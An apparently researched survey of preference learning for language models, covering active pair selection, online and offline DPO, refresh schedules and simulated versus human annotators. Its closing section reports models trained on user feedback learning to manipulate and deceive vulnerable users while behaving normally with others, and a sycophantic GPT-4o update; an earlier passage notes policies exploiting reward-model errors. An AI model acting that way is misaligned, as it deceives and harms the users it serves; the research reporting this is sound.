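| Random | 2 | 1.0 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback (best of four against another of the four) | 4 | 0.9 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| MaxMin (best against worst) | 30 | 3.3 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen (large Qwen against small Qwen) | 0 | 1.6 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
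| Infomax | 2 | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.8 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.6 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Infomax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB all trained worse policies than random selection did. These are established methods from research on bandits, problems in which a learner must try options to find out how good they are. MaxMinLCB picks the response with the best worst-case chance of beating any other, then pairs it with the response it is least likely to beat. All three methods also did worse than random selection on the three other prompt collections that Melikidze and colleagues tried.

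The difference in quality between the two responses in each pair may explain this. Double Thompson sampling paired excellent responses with each other, so its winners averaged 4.86 out of 5 and its losers 4.58. Every method with an average gap above 1.5 points improved the policy by more than 0.11, and every method with a gap of 1 point or less improved it by less than 0.05.

DRTS and DeltaUCB also needed far fewer labels than random selection. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs did better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs, hence the paper's claim that one-sixth of the data is enough. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match reward models trained on a full dataset without active selection.

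Repeated runs support the result for policies but not for reward models. Over five seeds, the policy's average gain was 0.114 with DRTS and 0.101 with DeltaUCB, each with a standard deviation of 0.006. Both gains are more than twice the gain from random selection. The reward model's average gain was 0.277 with DRTS and 0.282 with DeltaUCB, about the same as the 0.278 from random selection in the main experiment.

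Tuning may explain part of the drop from the main results to the repeated runs. Melikidze and colleagues tried twelve configurations for each active method and kept the ones that scored best on the evaluation benchmarks, choosing separately for policies and reward models. Because the results are noisy, the best of twelve tends to owe part of its score to luck. The repeated runs may also have used settings that were better for policies than for reward models.

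The advantage over random selection also depends on the training algorithm. With SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for response length and needs no reference model, random selection improved the policy by 0.166 and DRTS by 0.181. This gap of 0.015 equals the standard deviation between SimPO runs, so it could easily be noise. Random selection with SimPO also beat DRTS with DPO, but it needed a large dataset to do so, while DRTS and DeltaUCB came close to their best results with fewer pairs.

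The claim about one-sixth of the data also leaves out prior data. The selector was built on a published reward model, and the claim doesn't count the preference comparisons that other researchers had already used to train that model. In a specialist field without a good reward model, the selector might be much worse at predicting which responses are good, and the saving could shrink or disappear.

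### Why the results differ

The variety of the candidates probably explains much of the disagreement. Melikidze and colleagues reran DRTS with smaller groups of models:

| Models that supplied the responses | Policy's gain with DRTS |
|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.112 |
| 15 largest | 0.017 |
| 15 smallest | 0.073 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | 0.090 |

When the responses came only from the 15 largest models, most of the gain disappeared, presumably because there were few bad responses to contrast with the good ones. Using ten models of very different sizes worked much better. All of Oh and colleagues' candidates came from a single policy, so they may have been even more alike. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that the range and quality of the sampled responses strongly affect what DPO learns.

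But selection can still help when one model writes all the responses. Asghari and colleagues' online system did better when it chose among a single policy's responses than when it drew pairs at random. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, also found an advantage, by choosing prompts. They sampled five responses to each prompt from one model, and a reward model predicted the chance that each response would beat each other one. The variance of these predictions is the prompt's preference variance:

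PVar = average of (p − ½)² over all pairs

A question's variance is 0 if every pair of answers is a toss-up and close to 0.25 if nearly every pair has a clear winner. It is low for a question such as "Are you an AI assistant?", which produces nearly identical answers, and high for a question about how to hack a computer, which may produce both refusals and instructions.

Guo and colleagues prove that the size of DPO's update on a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance, so reducing the variance to one eighth halves the limit. In four tests, they trained one policy on the half of the prompts with the highest variance and another on a random half. The policy trained on the high-variance half had a higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points.

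They also report that the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts trained a better policy than the full dataset, with adjusted win rates of 34.3% and 32.5%. This doesn't show how much the selection rule contributed, because the comparison was with the full dataset and not with a random 10%. The policy trained on everything had stopped improving about two thirds of the way through, so a random 10% might have done nearly as well. (Guo and colleagues call the labels human, but UltraFeedback's labels came from a language model.)

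The choice of rule matters too. Oh and colleagues' rule and DRTS both select pairs with a large gap between the two responses, but DRTS measures the gap with a reward model's estimates of quality, while Oh and colleagues used DPO's implicit score. A large gap in implicit score produces a large update to the policy only when the rejected response has the higher score.

Muldrew and colleagues' policy made many confident mistakes, but it was an older, smaller model trained on only a few hundred comparisons. Oh and colleagues' newer models may have made fewer, which would fit the sceptics' argument. But that would be evidence against this selection rule more than against active selection in general, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active method.

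As Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues note in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, studies also disagree on whether pairs with large or small gaps are better. In Guo and colleagues' tests, choosing prompts by preference variance worked slightly better than choosing those with the largest gap between any two responses.

The random baselines also differed. Oh and colleagues drew random pairs from the current policy, so the pairs changed as the policy improved, while Melikidze and colleagues drew them from a fixed set of responses by 30 other models. Beating random pairs from the fixed set doesn't show that DRTS would beat random pairs from the current policy. A direct test would run DRTS, with its reward model, on the current policy's responses and compare it with random selection from the same responses.

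Differences between the judges explain less. Weak judges produced misleading win rates in Oh and colleagues' study, but active selection also lost with all the GPT-5 judges. Melikidze and colleagues' result doesn't depend on a language model's verdict, since without AlpacaEval 2 the policy's average gain in the main experiment was 0.083 with DRTS and 0.036 with random selection.

### When the extra computing pays for itself

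Oh and colleagues argue that the extra computation for active selection is hard to justify. That depends on the price of a label and the number of labels in each cycle. They trained for 625 steps with 64 pairs per step and used each pair four times, which implies about 10,000 labelled pairs. If each cycle labelled 64 pairs, there were about 156 cycles, and the 172 seconds that active selection added to each cycle came to about 7.5 hours in total.

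Assuming the graphics card costs $3 an hour, the extra computing costs about $22. If a person earns $15 an hour and takes a minute over each comparison, 10,000 labels cost $2,500. Active selection would then pay for itself by saving 1% of the labels.

More generally, suppose random selection needs k labels for every label that active selection needs. The two cost the same when the price of a label is

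price = (a − k · b) / (k − 1)

where a is the computing cost per label with active selection and b is the cost with random selection. If each cycle has 64 labels, a is about 0.24 cents and b is about 0.01 cents. Oh and colleagues don't state the number of labels per cycle, and they give their timings in "seconds per query", so the table also shows the less likely case of one label per cycle.

| Random labels needed to match 100 chosen ones | Break-even price with 64 labels per cycle | Break-even price with 1 label per cycle |
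|---|---|---|
| 101 | 22 cents | $14 |
| 110 | 2.2 cents | $1.43 |
| 200 | 0.2 cents | 14 cents |
| 600 | 0.03 cents | 2 cents |

The main cost of Melikidze and colleagues' method is instead generating responses, because 30 models have to answer every prompt. Generating all the responses to about 60,000 prompts took roughly 600 GPU hours, and the active learning loop took another 32. With one-sixth of the prompts, the two steps would take about 105 hours. Random selection would need only two responses for each of the 60,000 prompts, or about 40 hours if every response took the same time to generate. At $3 per GPU hour, the extra 65 hours cost about $195 and save 50,000 labels, so the method saves money if a label costs more than 0.4 cents.

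The cost of computing is therefore a weak objection to active selection when people supply the labels, as long as active selection reduces the number of labels needed. The cost matters more when a reward model supplies them, because each label is then very cheap. But if random selection needs no more labels than active selection, as in most of Oh and colleagues' settings, the extra computing isn't worth its cost at any label price.

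## Why fresh responses help, and how often they must be refreshed

Asghari and colleagues' online system beat offline training even when it drew its pairs at random, so the advantage can't come from better pair selection. It must come from having the current policy write the responses, from updating the models after every batch, or both. If fresh responses account for most of the advantage, a team may not need to update its models so often.

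Researchers have proposed several reasons why fresh responses might help:

- A changing policy covers more kinds of response, including good ones that the starting model rarely writes.
- Later responses are better, so the policy learns from better examples.
- DPO and similar losses may work badly on old responses.
- The penalty that keeps the policy close to the starting model may weaken when the responses are old.

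### Tests with the same labels

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the first three explanations in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on human comparisons and treated its preferences as the truth. This simulated annotator relabelled existing pairs of responses for four tasks: summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat. The offline policies trained directly on those pairs. For the online policies, a smaller preference model first learned from the same pairs and then judged fresh responses during training, so these policies used no extra labels from the simulated annotator.

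Both groups used the same loss, IPO, a relative of DPO. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally had higher win rates, and their best win rates were higher on all four tasks. Tang and colleagues had searched more widely for good offline settings than for online ones, so poor offline tuning is unlikely to explain the difference.

To test whether broad coverage was enough, they saved every pair of responses from an online run, along with the preference model's judgments, and trained a new policy on this record. Training on the record in its original order reproduces the online run. Shuffling it at random keeps the same responses and judgments, but the new policy no longer sees them at the time when it would have written those responses itself. The shuffled record came close to online training on chat, but on most tasks it was little better than ordinary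 offline data, so broad coverage was not enough. Mild shuffling did no harm, and performance fell only when the order was disturbed more.

Better responses weren't enough either, since an offline policy trained on pairs from the final online policy improved only slightly on the starting model. Training worked better on pairs in which the starting model had written at least one response.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give more weight to quality. In their experiments, better preferred responses consistently improved DPO, while the quality of the rejected responses made little difference. They also derive the policy that minimizes the DPO loss, assuming that preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently:

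π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · (share of y among preferred responses / share of y among rejected responses)^(1/β)

If a response makes up 2% of the preferred responses and 1% of the rejected ones, its weight doubles when β is 1 and grows about a thousandfold when β is 0.1. If it is equally common in both groups, its weight doesn't change, however good it is. This may partly explain Tang and colleagues' result, because a single strong policy had written both responses in each pair. But when they paired responses from two stages of an online run, the larger contrast didn't help.

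Tang and colleagues also tried a simpler loss that only imitates the winner of each pair. Online training still beat offline training on most tasks, but training on the shuffled record now did about as well as the online run, so coverage could explain the gap with this loss. The gap between online and offline training shrank only slowly as policies got larger. The largest was an 11-billion-parameter model from the older T5 family, so the results may not carry over to current models.

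### A penalty that weakens with distance

Tang and colleagues also found that offline policies were better than online ones at picking the winner of a pair in the dataset, but wrote worse responses. Offline training often lowered the probability of both responses in a pair, and lowered the rejected one's more. This ranks the pair correctly but moves probability to responses that nobody has compared.

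Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, attribute this to the penalty. (This is a different team from the one that compared the three settings for summarization.) DPO has no separate KL penalty, but near the start of training its loss is approximately

0.69 − (β/2) · ρ + (β²/8) · ρ²

where ρ is how much the log-probability of the preferred response has risen relative to that of the rejected one. The middle term rewards a larger gap, and the last term restrains it. When the current policy writes the responses, the last term pushes the policy in the same direction as a KL penalty would. When the starting model wrote them, it restrains the policy only on responses that the starting model tends to write. If the policy drifts into a style that the starting model never used, no old pair will pull it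 back.

Their remedy keeps the old data but reweights it. Each pair's weight depends on how likely the current policy is to write the two responses, relative to the starting model. If each response has become ten times less likely, the pair counts for a hundredth as much. A cap on the weights stops a few pairs from dominating. With a weak penalty, most of the other offline methods they tested on Reddit summaries peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined, while the weighted version held steady or kept improving. On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the weighted version's responses to the dataset's preferred ones 74% of the time, compared with 71% for ordinary DPO.

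These comparisons were with other offline methods, so they don't show how much of the online advantage the weights recover. Reweighting also can't supply a good response that is missing from the data.

### Why coverage improves from round to round

Suppose only one in a thousand of the starting model's summaries of advice posts includes the poster's question. A sample of 20,000 responses will contain about 20 such summaries. If people like them, training makes them more common. With β at 0.1, a score advantage of 0.3 is enough to make them about 20 times as likely under the best policy. Once their probability has risen to 0.02, the next 20,000 responses will contain about 400.

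An estimate of how often people prefer such a summary has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points with 20 examples and up to 2.5 points with 400. The starting model would have to write 400,000 responses to produce 400 examples.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, turn this into a theory. They describe each response by a list of features. Their target policy is the one with the best trade-off between score and KL penalty. They define a coverage number, C, as how much more the features vary under the target policy than under the policy writing the responses, in the direction where the gap is largest.

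1. The current policy writes n pairs of responses, and the annotator compares them.
2. DPO fits a new policy to this batch alone, with the starting model as the reference.
3. The squared distance between the new policy and the target is at most proportional to C/n, apart from logarithms.
4. A policy closer to the target has better coverage, so C falls, and the next batch of the same size produces a smaller error.

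Offline training never reaches the fourth step, because C stays at its initial value. To get within distance ε of the target, the two methods need roughly

offline labels = C / ε²

on-policy labels = (the larger of C and R²/ε²) · log(R/ε)

where R limits how far the starting model can be from the target. The logarithm is the number of rounds, and the term before it is the number of labels per round. If C is 1,000, R is 4 and ε is 0.1, offline training needs 100,000 labels. On-policy training needs about four rounds of 1,600, or roughly 6,000 in all.

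Kim and colleagues use the term "exponential separation" only for the extra labels that poor coverage requires. The on-policy formula still contains 1/ε², so the total saving doesn't keep growing as the target becomes more precise. In the same example, the saving falls from a factor of about 17 to about 10 at ε = 0.01. The formulas also leave out large constants, so they show how label requirements grow but not how many labels a project would need.

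For this to work, the first batch has to be large enough to include some of the useful summaries. If the policy had a one in 100,000 chance of producing a useful summary each time, a batch of 20,000 responses would have an 82% chance of containing none. The policy would then learn nothing about them, and would be just as unlikely to produce them in the second round.

The theory relies on strong assumptions. The annotator must follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and DPO must find the exact minimum of its loss in every round. The target policy must equal the starting model reweighted by a weighted sum of fixed features, and its responses must vary in every feature direction. A language model's features change during training, so these conditions hold at best approximately. The offline formula is also a worst case, which Kim and colleagues prove using a starting model badly skewed away from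 the target.

In their summarization experiment, on-policy DPO improved over five rounds, while offline DPO levelled off early and got worse after its first pass through the data. But on-policy DPO also had five times as many labels, because it got new ones in every round while offline DPO made five passes over the first round's labels. Tang and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on this point, because both of their groups started from the same labels.

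### When a model's own responses are worse

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found that fresh responses can be the wrong choice. They trained three models with DPO for two rounds. In each round, the model learned either from its own current responses or from existing ones in the UltraFeedback dataset. The same simulated annotator labelled both. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

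| Responses in round 1, then round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Existing, then existing | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Existing, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then existing | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama did best with its own responses in both rounds. Zephyr did best when it started with the existing responses and then switched to its own, and it did worst with its own responses in both rounds. Phi-2's win rates barely changed. They were near 5% on a benchmark of 805 prompts, so differences of a point or so could easily be noise.

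Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, the model can't yet predict which responses people prefer, so it needs varied responses to learn from. In the second, it can write good responses and benefits more from high-quality ones. They tested this by training Zephyr on Llama's responses, which were better than the existing ones but less varied. In the first round, Llama's responses raised Zephyr's win rate by 5 points, while the existing ones raised it by 13. In a second round, after a first on the existing responses, Llama's responses added 9 points, compared with 3 for the existing ones and 13 for Zephyr's own.

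One way to find out which stage a model has reached is to compare its own responses with the existing ones for the same prompts. The rule is to train the model on its own responses if they win more than half of these comparisons. Before any preference training, Llama's responses won 62%, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. Following the rule led to the better data in eight of nine cases. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Its responses then won 58% of the comparisons, but the existing data still helped more.

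These results are compatible with the coverage theory. Kim and colleagues point out that if another model writes the responses, the relevant coverage is that model's. A weak model may almost never write a good answer, while a dataset of other models' responses contains many. They also propose a mixed method that takes half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed set covering all the feature directions. In theory, this method needs only two rounds, and the number of labels no longer depends on the starting model's coverage. But the developer has to know the features and calculate a suitable set of responses for every prompt.

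### How often to refresh

Lanchantin and colleagues tested several refresh intervals, from every training step to never. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on mathematics problems and, separately, on chat prompts.

| Refresh interval | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard score (GPT-4o judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Never (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
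| Every 100 steps | 58.9% | Unstable | Unstable |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Every 5 steps | Not reported | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Every step (online) | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |

On mathematics, refreshing the responses every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing them at every step. On chat, refreshing every 10 steps recovered most of the online advantage. The chat results differed little from those with a refresh at every step, except on Arena-Hard, where the score was seven points lower and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Lanchantin and colleagues used only one starting model, so another might tolerate more or less delay between refreshes.

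Their result fits Tang and colleagues' finding that mild shuffling is harmless. Other fields have begun to rely on occasional refreshing. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) uses it to design proteins, because researchers can then generate and evaluate candidates in large batches between training steps.

Frequent refreshing doesn't prevent the loss of variety that worried Bai and colleagues. In the mathematics runs, the policy's choice of next word became much more predictable under every schedule that refreshed the responses. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no such change in offline training, but they measured predictability on responses from the starting model, so their measurement couldn't have revealed one.

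### What weekly batches allow

The chat runs went through 1,000 prompts in 32 steps, or about 31 comparisons per step. Ten steps therefore used about 310 comparisons, and 100 steps about 3,100. Bai and colleagues' weekly rounds averaged 4,400. At the same batch size, a week's labels would last about 140 steps, longer than the interval that made chat training unstable. Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, but how far the policy moves between refreshes probably matters more. A team can measure this without labels, using the KL divergence from last week's policy.

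The responses can also be newer than the labels. During the week, a reward model can judge the policy's new responses, as a preference model did in Tang and colleagues' online runs. That model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original data, so the annotators should spend the next week comparing the latest policy's responses. Before retraining the reward model on these comparisons, the team can check how many of them the old model predicts correctly. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the policy has changed too much while training on outdated labels, although Bai and colleagues found that some drop is normal as responses improve.

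Before the first round, the team can use Sun and colleagues' check to decide whether to start with the model's own responses or existing ones. For each of 200 prompts, annotators compare a response from the model with one from an existing dataset. The standard error of the win rate is about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a model like Zephyr, whose responses won only 40% of comparisons. Training for such a model should start with the existing responses and switch to the model's own later.

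Rounds can differ in size. Kim and colleagues' analysis suggests collecting more labels early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when the policy needs precise corrections. If the annotators' weekly capacity is fixed, the team can make the first round larger by waiting two weeks before the first refresh. At 2,000 comparisons a week, the annotators read 4,000 responses, so a type of response with probability 0.001 appears about eight times in two weeks. If that is enough for training to raise its probability to 0.02, it will appear about 240 times in the next three weeks, compared with about 12 times without a refresh.

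## Do results with simulated annotators hold for people?

In most published experiments, the annotator was a program. A team that plans its batches from those results assumes that its human annotators will answer as the program did.

The simplest simulated annotators compare each response with a known standard. Nguyen and colleagues' program picked the summary closer to a reference text, and simulated robot tasks come with a reward function that can decide any comparison. This approach works best when a question has a right answer. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that human and synthetic labels matched on 97.5% of 3,212 samples from tasks with reference answers.

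Asghari and colleagues instead sample choices from the probabilities given by a reward model trained on real people's choices. This simulator is much larger than the policies they train. They argue that its choices are therefore more complex than those policies, as people's choices may be, which makes the results more likely to hold for people. But the simulator follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and people may not.

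Researchers can also ask a language model which response is better, as Muldrew and colleagues did with GPT-4. In *DxHF* (2025), a language model scores each text from 0 to 1, and a separate setting, β, determines how reliably the simulated annotator picks the higher score. For two texts, this amounts to

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β · (s(A) − s(B)))

If the scores are 0.8 and 0.6, the annotator picks the better text 73% of the time when β is 5 and 98% of the time when β is 20. When β is 0, it picks at random.

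### The case for simulation

Researchers simulate annotators mainly because human labels are expensive. In *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator for training chatbots on preferences, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) put the price of 1,000 comparisons at $300 from crowdworkers and $6 from language models. Oh and colleagues compared active and random selection using 162 training runs with about 10,000 labels each. At those prices, the labels would cost about $486,000 from people and less than $10,000 from a simulator. Few teams could pay for three human-labeled runs of every combination, and even three runs left many of Oh and colleagues' results uncertain.

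Experiments with simulated annotators are also easier to repeat. A researcher can change one line of an algorithm and run it again with exactly the same annotator, while a new group of people might differ from the last. When the simulated preferences come from a known reward function, the researcher can use that function to measure the trained policy's true performance.

### B-Pref's imperfect teachers

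Early experiments on robot control often used a perfect annotator, which always picked the clip with the higher total reward. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) added five kinds of imperfect annotator, which they call teachers.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | Picks at random, with Bradley-Terry probabilities |
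| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Refuses to answer if neither clip earns much reward |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the two totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives each moment 0.9 times the weight of the next one |

For the myopic teacher, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an older method, PrefPPO, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE did better on most of them, but both methods often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers, which gave random wrong answers. Treating each label as only 95% certain when training the reward model hardly helped. Skipped questions and ties were much less harmful. On the harder walking task, training with the Skip or Equal teacher worked better than training with the oracle.

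On the same task, PEBBLE learned more when it asked about pairs that its reward models were uncertain about than when it asked about random pairs. This held even with the Equal teacher, which labeled more of the uncertain pairs than of the random pairs as ties. A tie is the correct label for two equally good clips, but if the labeling form makes people pick one, they pick at random, and the resulting label looks like any other.

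B-Pref's noise types are still in use. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five to every question.

### AlpacaFarm's noisy language models

Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with the majority of human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). It was still a poor simulator because it was too consistent. When policies learned from people's labels, their win rates rose at first and then fell as training went on, because the policies exploited errors in the reward model. Win rates did not fall this way when the labels came from GPT-4. With GPT-4's labels, generating 1,024 responses and keeping the highest-scoring one also looked much better than training with PPO, which contradicted the results with people.

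To fix this, Dubois and colleagues used 13 simulated annotators, built from different models and prompts, and reversed 25% of their answers at random. The fall in win rates then reappeared.

They also ranked the methods twice, once with simulated labels and judges and once with human ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 without systems they hadn't trained themselves, such as ChatGPT. This is good evidence that simulation can rank training methods. But all the methods learned from comparisons of the starting model's responses. None chose which comparisons to have labelled or collected new ones during training, so the test covers only offline training, not the active or online settings.

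### Checks with newer models

More recent studies show that agreement depends heavily on the task. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed with one another on nearly 80% of comparisons, and they agreed with language models about as often or more often, up to 90% for one pairing. Persuasiveness is harder to judge. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on only 56% of the pairs of arguments, so there was hardly any shared human preference for a simulator to match.

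An average agreement rate can also hide lower agreement on the pairs that matter most. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) found that language-model labels matched the majority vote of three people on 81.3% of 400 response pairs from dementia-care dialogues. The human annotators agreed well with each other on pairs that compared a trained model with a much weaker one, with a kappa of 0.78 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). When the trained model was compared with GPT-5.4, kappa fell to 0.43, and the annotators' written reasons showed different priorities. An active learner that looks for close pairs would ask more questions of the second kind.

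Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested whole conversations. They had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then compared them with 31 language models playing the same customers. On an index of similarity to people, the best model scored 76.0 out of 100, while people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulated customers were too cooperative and seldom pushed back when the assistant made a mistake. Their ratings were also too generous, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings too high by 18% of the scale. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people.

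Generous ratings do little harm in a comparison if both responses get the same bonus, because the bonus cancels out. Failing to object to mistakes does more harm, because such feedback trains the policy less strongly to avoid them.

### Active learning and close pairs

In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of robot clips and compared the people's choices with the task's true reward. People picked the lower-reward clip more often when the two clips were closer in reward.

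They also argue that ensemble disagreement tends to select these close pairs. The logistic curve is steepest at 50%, so the same uncertainty about scores produces more disagreement about the winner when the scores are close. When that uncertainty is small, the variance of the predictions is nearly six times as large for a tied pair as for a pair with a two-point lead. The argument assumes that the ensemble is equally uncertain about every response. It doesn't apply to ties the ensemble has learned to recognize, so the problem should be worst early in training.

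Simulations with uniform noise can't reveal this problem. Suppose that in one fifth of pairs, the responses are so close that people answer at random, and they never make mistakes on the rest. Their overall error rate is 10%, the same as the Mistake teacher's. The table shows the answers people would give under different selection rules.

| Selection rule | Share of close pairs it asks about | Wrong labels if 10% of all answers are wrong | Wrong labels if only close pairs cause errors |
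|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Prefers uncertain pairs | 80% | 10% | 40% |
| Prefers large gaps | 0% | 10% | 0% |

All three rules look equally reliable with uniform noise, but when the noise is on close pairs, a rule that prefers uncertain pairs gets random answers to four out of every five questions. A test with uniform noise would therefore overstate this rule's performance. It may also understate the advantage of the large-gap rules that did well for Melikidze and colleagues, because people can easily answer the questions those rules choose.

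The two kinds of noise also affect the learned scores differently. If 10% of answers are wrong regardless of the gap in quality, the Bradley-Terry model can never give the better response more than a 90% chance, so it underestimates large gaps. Random answers about true ties don't distort the scores in this way, since 50% is the correct prediction, but they mostly waste labels. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes noise that grows as the gap shrinks as more realistic than uniform noise. Real errors probably combine both, because a distracted labeler can get an easy question wrong too.

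One remedy is to choose questions that are both informative and easy to answer. S-EPOA multiplies a measure of ensemble disagreement by a measure of how much the two behaviours are expected to differ. In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) let annotators decline to choose, then use those refusals to learn which pairs people find hard to tell apart. But avoiding hard questions has a drawback, because a learner can't locate the exact boundary between two choices without seeing some decisions close to it (*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, 2021).

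Using a dataset of human labels doesn't always solve the problem. *RLTHF* (2025) sends people the comparisons that are hardest for a reward model, which are also the ones where existing labels are most often wrong. For its experiments, it trained a reward model on all the human labels and reversed those that didn't match the model's predictions, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a set of Reddit summaries. The resulting labels then served as the truth. This probably removed many mistakes, but it also removed cases where people consistently want something that the reward model can't predict.

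### Mixing human and model labels

If people are expensive and models are unreliable, a system could use both. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics problems.

1. The policy answers each question eight times.
2. The system treats a response with the most common answer as preferred and one with the least common answer as rejected.
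3. If the most common answer is common enough, the system keeps the pair without asking anyone.
4. An outside annotator checks 300 pairs per round. Some are the pairs with the least agreement, and others are confident pairs whose questions are unlike those the policy has already answered correctly.
5. DPO trains the policy on both sets of labels.

The confident pairs need checking because a model can make the same mistake eight times. On a set of grade-school math problems, 83% of the confident pairs that the system sent for checking in the fourth round were wrong.

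After four rounds, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on these problems had risen from 23.5% to 43.6%. The best purely active method reached 39.4%, and random selection reached 34.6%. Xu and colleagues also prove that adding model labels reduces the policy's shortfall by a factor of at least

√(1 + N_model · (1 − 2ε)² / N_clean)

where N_model and N_clean are the numbers of labels from the model and the annotator, and ε is the model's error rate. With 300 clean labels and 3,000 model labels, the factor is 2.7 if the model is wrong 10% of the time and only 1.2 if it is wrong 40% of the time.

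Although the paper's subtitle is *Co-Active LLM Preference Learning with Human-AI Synergy*, the pairs in the main experiments were labeled by GPT-5, which was given the correct answers, and not by a person. A person given the hardest questions without an answer key would make more mistakes, but the theorem assumes that the annotator makes none. It also assumes that the model's errors are spread evenly. On questions of taste, the most common answer isn't necessarily the one people prefer.

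### Few answers, no room for mistakes

With thousands of labels, random mistakes partly cancel out. With only eight answers and a 10% error rate, there is a 57% chance of at least one mistake, and each answer has a large effect. In the earlier example with three types of user, two choices of A raised the predicted chance of A from 50% to 80%. If the person picks the other option by mistake the second time, the prediction returns to 50%, where it started.

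The system could ask every question three times and take the majority answer, which would cut a 10% error rate to 3%. But this triples the number of questions, and people may remember their first answer and repeat it.

A further problem with simulated users is that language models are much worse at imitating one particular person than at predicting what most people prefer. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) had models predict individual learners' ratings. For many models, the correlation with the real ratings was only about 0.1. Adding examples helped every model, but the highest correlation was 0.479. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gave a language model a person's first few comparisons and written reasons, but the model's predictions were still too inaccurate to replace human evaluation.

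This makes small studies with real people, such as the one with PReF's volunteers, more valuable than their size suggests.

### Annotators who change over time

Asghari and colleagues' simulator answers every question by the same rule, but people get tired. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue among the causes of variation in human labels, along with instructions, expertise and interface design.

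Labeler fatigue affects online training differently from offline training. Suppose labelers make mistakes on 5% of comparisons in the morning and 20% in the evening. An offline dataset is usually shuffled, so each training batch mixes morning and evening labels. An online system trains on labels as they arrive, so the evening's labels determine its last updates of the day.

People's tastes can also change, which should favour online training because old labels no longer describe what people want. But new answers alone don't show whether tastes have changed or labelers are tired. Repeating some comparisons from previous weeks would help. Labelers are probably tired if their answers to these have become more random, and tastes have probably changed if the answers have consistently reversed.

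The policy itself can change annotators' preferences. Someone who reads hundreds of long, confident answers may come to expect them and mark down a short answer that admits uncertainty. A fixed simulator can't be influenced this way.

### Training on live users' reactions

Paid annotators follow instructions, but a chatbot's users only react to what they see. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained language models to get positive reactions from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify those users and behaved normally with everyone else.

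A milder version of this problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

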